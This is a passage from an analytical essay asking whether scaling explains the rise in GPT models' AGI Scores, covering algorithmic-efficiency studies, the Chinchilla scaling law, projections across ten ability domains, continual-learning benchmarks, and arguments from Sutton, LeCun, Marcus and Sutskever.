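Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the computation that developers were using in 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72%, the better balance for 16% and everything else for 12%. The first two gains grow with scale, so a developer who kept training larger transformers without inventing anything new would still appear to make steady progress in methods when compared with an LSTM.

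This partly supports the scaling side. If GPT-5's network differs from GPT-4's only in small refinements of this kind, those refinements probably explain little of the 30 points. But the largest gain in the study came from replacing one architecture with another. The study also covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the most obvious difference between the two models.

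The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI describes the researchers as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The version that Epoch AI discusses put the total gain above 20,000-fold, at about eight times as much computation as in the calculation above. The figure of 3,360 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

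In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative public recipe for building a model and a representative public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Over that period, better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

The newer text collections helped because researchers had filtered them better, for example by training a classifier to pick out useful pages. The amount of text was probably not the reason, because by the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest training runs would have used roughly six billion tokens, fewer than the nine billion in the 2019 collection. Better filtering isn't scaling in the usual sense, although people often treat "more data" and "better data" as the same thing.

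In both studies, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold combined gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Patel and Han's combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold. Measuring each cause separately and multiplying the results will therefore overestimate the total.

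Patel and Han warn that better text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning rather than pre-training.

### Estimating the shares

Epoch AI combines software and scale in a quantity called effective compute, which is the efficiency gain from better methods and data multiplied by the computation actually used. The author's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Together these figures give:

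share due to computation = log 4.1 ÷ (log 4.1 + log 10) ≈ 38%

With twofold software progress, added computation would account for 67% of the growth in effective compute, and with fiftyfold progress it would account for 27%. An earlier study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, implies about 62% for language models up to 2023. So the share may be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. These figures can't be converted into shares of the 30-point gain, because nobody knows how much computation went into GPT-4 or GPT-5, or how many points a given increase would add.

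A comparison that holds computation roughly constant is easier to interpret. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 (2020), but it does much better on the exam questions in MMLU. Scale can't explain that difference. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training computation. In such cases the small model needs little computation partly because someone has already trained a large one.

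### Evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind provided some of the best recent evidence for scale. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on its internal index of capabilities, and that the company attributed this to more computation and greater organisational investment. Unlike outsiders, Google DeepMind knows what it spent, but it didn't say how much each factor contributed, and organisational investment could include better data, better training methods or more researchers.

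Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If developers could reach higher scores only by training and running larger models, the cost of an old score would fall only as fast as hardware and electricity got cheaper, which is much slower. Better methods, better data and smaller models that do the work of large ones must account for much of the drop.

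Falling costs are not direct evidence about what raises the highest scores. A developer may learn to match an existing score for less money but still need a larger model to beat it. Epoch AI's newsletter article has more direct evidence that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Epoch AI considers better data the most likely reason.

Some gains in 2026 came from the design of the whole system. For example, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In July, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice model with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the smoother conversation to this architecture, and testers strongly preferred GPT-Live to the old voice mode. Natural conversation counts for one point of the AGI Score. The old design often mistook a pause for the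 end of a turn, which would have made that point hard to get.

These results are compatible. More computation can improve Google DeepMind's most capable models, while better data lets developers reproduce last year's abilities with less computation and a new harness helps a trained model use the abilities it already has. But the results make it hard to maintain that scale was the only thing improving, either between GPT-4 and GPT-5 or afterwards.

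### The reply from the scaling side

A defender of scaling can accept all these other causes and argue that they depend on scale. Reinforcement learning is the best example. If a model makes 64 attempts at each problem during training and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one attempt will succeed on about 96% of problems, and training has something to reinforce. If the chance is one in 10,000, the model will succeed on fewer than 1% of problems and learn almost nothing. A model may need to reach a certain level through pre-training before reinforcement learning is worth doing.

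When two causes depend on each other like this, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. In an invented example, more scale alone raises a score from 27 to 35, reasoning training alone raises it from 27 to 30, and both together raise it to 57. Scale contributes 8 points if we add it first and 27 if we add it last. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because 19 of the 30 points gained require both changes.

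Patel and Han similarly argue that recent changes to the transformer mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, since they kept those runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring only how much computation the changes save on a small model misses this benefit. On this account, much of the work that looks like an alternative to scaling helped make it possible.

The transformer has also lasted. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, doesn't look very different from GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although it uses a different form of attention and sends each token through only some of its parameters. Developers have since added images, sound and reinforcement learning but, as far as outsiders can tell, kept the basic design. If "the same architecture" means a transformer in this broad sense, that half of the premise is probably true of GPT-4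 and of GPT-5's main models.

Scale alone doesn't explain the difference between the two generations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also added image and audio input, trained models to reason, and connected several models with a router. It probably used better training text too, and it may have increased the computation by an amount it hasn't published. Calling all of these changes "scaling" because the models still use transformers would make "more scaling" include training methods and components that nobody has invented yet.

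## Judging whether more scaling would reach a full score

Whatever raised the score from 27% to 57%, anyone who expects scaling to produce a full score has to show that it will add the other 43 points. The easiest argument is to extend the trend in the published scores, but the answer depends heavily on which scores one uses.

### Two projections from the same table

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months apart. The total rose by 30 points in that time, or slightly more than a point a month. At that rate, the missing 43 points would take about 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

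The other projection applies the same rule to each domain separately. A domain that gained four points in the first 29 months gains four more in the next 29, but its score can't exceed ten.

| Ability domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | January 2028 | Highest it ever gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
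| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, domain by domain** | **27** | **57** | **71** | **77** |
| **Total, straight line** | **27** | **57** | **87** | **100** |

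The projections differ because the domains that produced most of the gain have little room left to improve. The mathematics and reading-and-writing domains supplied ten of the 30 points and are now at their maximum. Reasoning and hearing supplied 13 more and can add only seven more between them. The straight-line projection can hold only if other domains improve faster, including the three whose scores didn't change.

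Neither projection is a forecast. A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that progress is linear. Other curves also pass through 27% and 57%. If the score grew by a constant percentage each month, it would reach 100% in mid-2027. If it followed an S-curve that flattens near the top, it would pass 95% in the summer of 2030 and never quite reach 100%.

A different starting score would also change the date. If image and voice software had added eight points to GPT-4's score (an invented figure), the straight line would reach 100% in spring 2030, more than a year later.

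The ceiling of 77% is no more reliable. It drops to 68% if we project the parts of each domain instead of whole domains, because more of the parts showed no change. A score that hasn't changed can also change later. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, and GPT-3 presumably would have too. Projecting from those two scores would have given GPT-5 a zero, but it scored seven.

The disagreement about scaling is over memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for all 23 points that the domain-by-domain projection never reaches. Anyone who expects scaling to produce a full score has to explain why it would start to raise scores in those domains. A grader could compare the projections now by scoring a current model. For December 2026, the straight-line projection is about 74% and the domain-by-domain projection is about 67%.

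### What scaling laws predict

Researchers who believe in scaling have much better evidence than two scores. They have trained hundreds of models of different sizes and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error left even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra error from using a finite model and finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

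Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation. The last column in the table below converts L into the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing between.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | L | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
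| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes about half of the remaining avoidable error. This regularity gave companies a reason to spend heavily on models before knowing what those models would be able to do. But each increase removes less error than the one before, because there is less left to remove.

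The formula predicts errors on text, which don't convert to points on the AGI Score at a fixed rate. L is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with reasoning or geometry, so a small drop in L could come from learning more surnames or from learning to do algebra.

Ability scores can also jump while L improves smoothly. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step is 80%, it solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think a new ability had appeared suddenly. This also makes it hard to predict which abilities the next model will have.

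### Data, cost and diminishing returns

The third row of the table requires 140 trillion tokens, and one more row would require 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text, generate it with other models or train on video, but the formula describes fresh text of consistent quality and may not apply to these substitutes.

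Money also limits scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At constant prices, training with 100 times as much compute would cost more than $10 billion, and training with 10,000 times as much would cost more than $1 trillion. Cheaper chips and better methods lower these figures, but improvements from better methods don't count as scaling.

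Altman wrote in early 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He meant this optimistically, but it implies that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. If the AGI Score followed this rule and the first 30 points had taken a hundredfold increase in resources (nobody has published the real figure), the other 43 would take a further increase of about 740-fold.

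### The three domains that did not move

More resources might not help with the 23 missing points in speed, memory retrieval and memory storage, for different reasons in each.

Speed is the clearest case, because a larger network of the same design does more arithmetic for every token and so answers more slowly on the same hardware. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed, mostly on tasks with images, sound or a mouse. Faster chips and better engineering could recover those points, but a bigger model would make them harder to recover.

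Four of the six points missing from retrieval are for avoiding hallucinations. Larger models know more facts, so they have fewer occasions to guess, but whether they guess when they don't know is a separate matter. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing. Deducting points for wrong answers would change that incentive for models of any size. This is consistent with GPT-5's small model declining to answer much more often than its predecessor.

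A model with fixed parameters retains nothing from one session to the next, however large it is. Under the published rules, it therefore scores zero on memory storage, so scaling it can never raise its total score above 90%.

A defender of scaling could object to the rules and let the model keep one endless session. But someone who read all day, every day, would take in roughly 117 million tokens in a year, and standard attention would have to make more than 10,000 times as many comparisons for that many tokens as for a context window of one million. Nobody needs to remember every word, though, and a good set of notes would be far shorter. Better models might learn to keep such notes, which is the most promising version of the scaling argument for memory.

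### The case for scaling

The most famous argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers made quick progress by building their own knowledge into programs, but those programs later lost to general methods of search and learning that kept improving as computers got faster.

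In his essay, Sutton argues for methods that scale, but not for scaling the transformer in particular. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described large language models as a dead end because they imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions. If he is right about both, the next method to win by using more computation will be something other than a large language model.

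The writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Once researchers have an architecture that scales, he argued, they can keep training larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In his account, a model first reduces its error by learning spelling and grammar, then common facts. The remaining errors are in places where prediction requires understanding, such as the last line of a detective story that names the murderer. To keep improving, the model has to learn whatever produces the right name.

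This was a bold prediction in 2020, when many researchers regarded GPT-3 as a curiosity, and it has done better than most in the field. But it does not cover everything in the ten domains. Training on text prediction rewards a model for working out who the murderer is in a detective story, but not for remembering next week what a particular user said.

By 2025 the heads of the leading laboratories were speaking as if AGI was close. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman saying that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view" and repeats Dario Amodei's forecast of 2026. Neither man claimed in these statements that scale alone would be enough. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that developers should push scaling as far as it would go because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would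 be necessary.

### The case against

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). He thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as an LLM has read. He wants machines that learn to predict what will happen and use those predictions to plan.

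LeCun's argument explains specific weaknesses, such as those in vision and physical intuition, better than it explains a general limit. Most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth take in none of it but are as intelligent as anyone else.

Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that larger networks would remain unreliable and keep making things up. He proposed combining them with symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate explicit rules and facts.

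Many people took Ilya Sutskever's doubts more seriously because he had helped start the scaling era as OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2025, also in an interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks the main problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared current models to a student who has drilled for 10,000 hours but may have worse judgement than one who has practised for 100. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

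Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in 2024 and offered a proof that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who has a perfect learning method and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She must find a program of limited size that responds as a person would at least somewhat more often than chance. They show that any efficient method guaranteed to do this could also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The resources required would therefore grow faster than any polynomial as the situations became more complex.

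In a published reply, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows behaviour to follow almost any pattern, but it has to work for human behaviour, which is highly structured. A repaired version would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the kinds of pattern that particular learning systems find easily.

This objection seems right. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a network of three nodes is intractable in the worst case. People still routinely train networks with billions of parameters, because real data isn't the worst case. Even if van Rooij's conclusion held, it would apply to every method of learning from examples, so it would give no reason to prefer a new architecture to a larger transformer.

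### What researchers said in surveys

In the most quoted survey on this question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey accompanies a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It had 475 participants, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

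TechSpot reported the result as the opinion of all 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people, who may have had unusually strong opinions about AGI.

The survey question's wording matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" could mean today's models with more computation, or everything researchers now know how to do. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more invention and expects it next year should answer "unlikely", and so should someone who thinks AGI is a century away. The survey shows that most respondents doubted scaling alone, but it gives little evidence of how far off they thought AGI was.

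It is also dated, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists shortcomings the panel saw in systems at the time, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of events and weak causal reasoning. The criticism of planning looks weaker now that agents can work through long projects, but the criticism about continual learning looks as strong as it did then.

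No newer survey seems to have repeated the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the most recent large survey of AI authors that they could find in early 2026. That survey, conducted in 2023, covered dates but not methods. The respondents' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues also point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. Counting opinions is a poor way to settle the matter when even the best-informed people disagree this much.

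### One breakthrough and ordinary engineering

Khoja and Hiscott fall between the two camps. For each domain in which GPT-5 lost points, they ask whether closing the gap requires ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift like the pre-trained transformer.

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary work will be enough to close almost all of the gaps. For example, voice models from the start-up Sesame AI were well ahead of those from the big companies, so hearing may lag only because the big companies haven't made it a priority. Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often than OpenAI's, which suggests that the problem is solvable. Intuitive physics looks harder. On IntPhys 2, a Meta test of whether models can judge if the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still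 expect general progress to help.

The one exception is continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His co-authors on the definition haven't endorsed these odds.

The forecast assumes that ordinary engineering will achieve a great deal. A perfect solution to memory storage would raise GPT-5 from 57% to only 67%, so at least 28 more points would have to come from other domains. The article lists five remaining problems: continual learning, visual reasoning, physical intuition, hallucination and spatial memory. If these were independent and a high score required solving all five, each would need an 87% chance of being solved by the end of 2028 for the overall odds to reach 50%. Better vision would help with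 three of them, so they aren't fully independent and Khoja can be somewhat less confident about each, but he still has to be fairly confident about all five.

His later estimate is higher than it looks. Going from 50% by the end of 2028 to 80% two years later implies that, if no such model exists by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one appears in the next two years. But failure by 2028 would presumably suggest that at least one of the problems was harder than expected, which is a reason to lower the odds.

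The straight line through the AGI Scores passes 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's 50% date. The agreement is a coincidence, since he reasoned from the gaps rather than from the line. Counting them as two pieces of evidence for the same date would be a mistake.

### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers have tried three ways of letting a model keep what it learns: leaving everything in a long context window, saving notes outside the model, and changing the model's parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the term "continual learning" only for the third.

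*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two. In one of its tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. The system scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries, so remembering the quirks helps. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

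A strong model might do well on such a task without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with its memory wiped before every question. Their measure of learning is:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had a similar average gain of 25.4% over six kinds of task. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. A more elaborate system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons came tenth, with 8.6%, although it cost the most to run. Systems often persisted in early mistakes even after receiving feedback that they were wrong.

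This result is better for scaling than the authors' pessimistic summary suggests. A long context window, the least inventive of the methods, beat software designed specifically for memory. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had similarly predicted that longer contexts and better notes would make a plain form of continual learning quite useful in 2026 and 2027. But Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts fail over days and weeks, which sequences of a few dozen questions don't test.

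*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real work. It has 120 tasks based on professional jobs. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and a system must pass one to unlock the next. All the models had frozen parameters but could keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Two GPT-5.6 models passed 33.2%.

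The percentages are low partly because a system that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest. A system with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete all five about 24% of the time and pass about 46% of the total, which is very close to the best result. So Opus 5 probably passed about three quarters of the assignments it was allowed to attempt. Apparently no run was done with the memory wiped, so it is hard to tell how many failures happened because the system didn't learn and how many because the assignments were hard.

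Changing the parameters remains the least developed approach. *TFGN* (May 2026) says that every leading language model in use is frozen when its training ends. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prose, then on Python code, then on mathematics, it responded to ordinary prose prompts with Python. This experiment shows why simply retraining a model each night on that day's conversations doesn't work, though someone might call that "more data" and therefore scaling. *TFGN* proposes a different architecture to prevent the forgetting.

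*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts one after another to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on varied statements of a fact, rather than one repeated sentence, helped the models use the fact to answer new questions. Some facts that a model no longer produced still left a trace in the probabilities it gave to words, so forgetting was sometimes a failure of retrieval. The study included LoRA, a small set of extra parameters trained while the rest stay fixed, which Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested as a possible memory module. The findings are useful, but the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

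Some people expected faster progress. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Amodei saying that continual learning might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argued that learning in a model's parameters could be closer than most people assumed. With less than a month of 2026 left, the published tests don't support Douglas's prediction, unless good notes count as a satisfying solution. A laboratory may have something better that it hasn't released.

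LeCun's side has also made progress. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, 2026) describes a model of the physical world that LeCun helped develop. The model adjusts while planning, for instance when an object is lighter than it was in training. This new design can therefore learn after training, though in a much narrower setting than an office job.

### Vision and hallucination in 2026

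Models have become far better at reasoning about grids since GPT-5, as the ARC-AGI-2 results from 2026 show. Khoja and Hiscott had expected ordinary engineering to be enough for this improvement, and as far as outsiders can tell, it was. But developers usually give models these puzzles as rows of digits, so the results measure reasoning more than sight. In 2026, even the larger models did worse on mathematics problems when given them as pictures.

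There is less evidence on hallucination. In late 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro answered more factual questions correctly than any other model, but when it didn't know an answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. This is consistent with the idea that larger models know more, while training determines how cautious they are. It is unclear whether any 2026 model meets the AGI Score's limit of 5% wrong answers without search.

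### Which sceptical predictions have failed

Several specific predictions about what language models could never do were wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models could answer such questions within about a year.

He also argued that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, an answer of 500 tokens has only a 0.7% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but he assumed that a model can't notice and repair a mistake. Reasoning models routinely do both. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 they were producing research-level proofs many pages long.

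The wall Marcus predicted has not appeared, if a wall means that progress stops. He can fairly reply that the improvements came with reinforcement learning, code execution and search, and that he had recommended adding other methods to plain networks. His complaint about made-up answers has held up better than his prediction of a wall. The evidence is similarly mixed for Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, who called the vast investments in scaling misplaced. More computation has kept improving results, but rarely without new training methods.

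Sutskever's prediction has been the most accurate so far, since scaling hasn't stalled and continual learning is still missing. His claim that models generalise much worse than people is harder to judge, because GPT-6 Astra now learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but it was trained on far more text than any person could read.

LeCun's central claim, that scaling up language models won't be enough on its own, remains untested. To test it, a laboratory would have to train a much larger model using 2023 methods, with no reasoning training, new harness or memory software, and then grade it on all ten abilities. No company has a commercial reason to do that, since adding those improvements is cheaper and works better.
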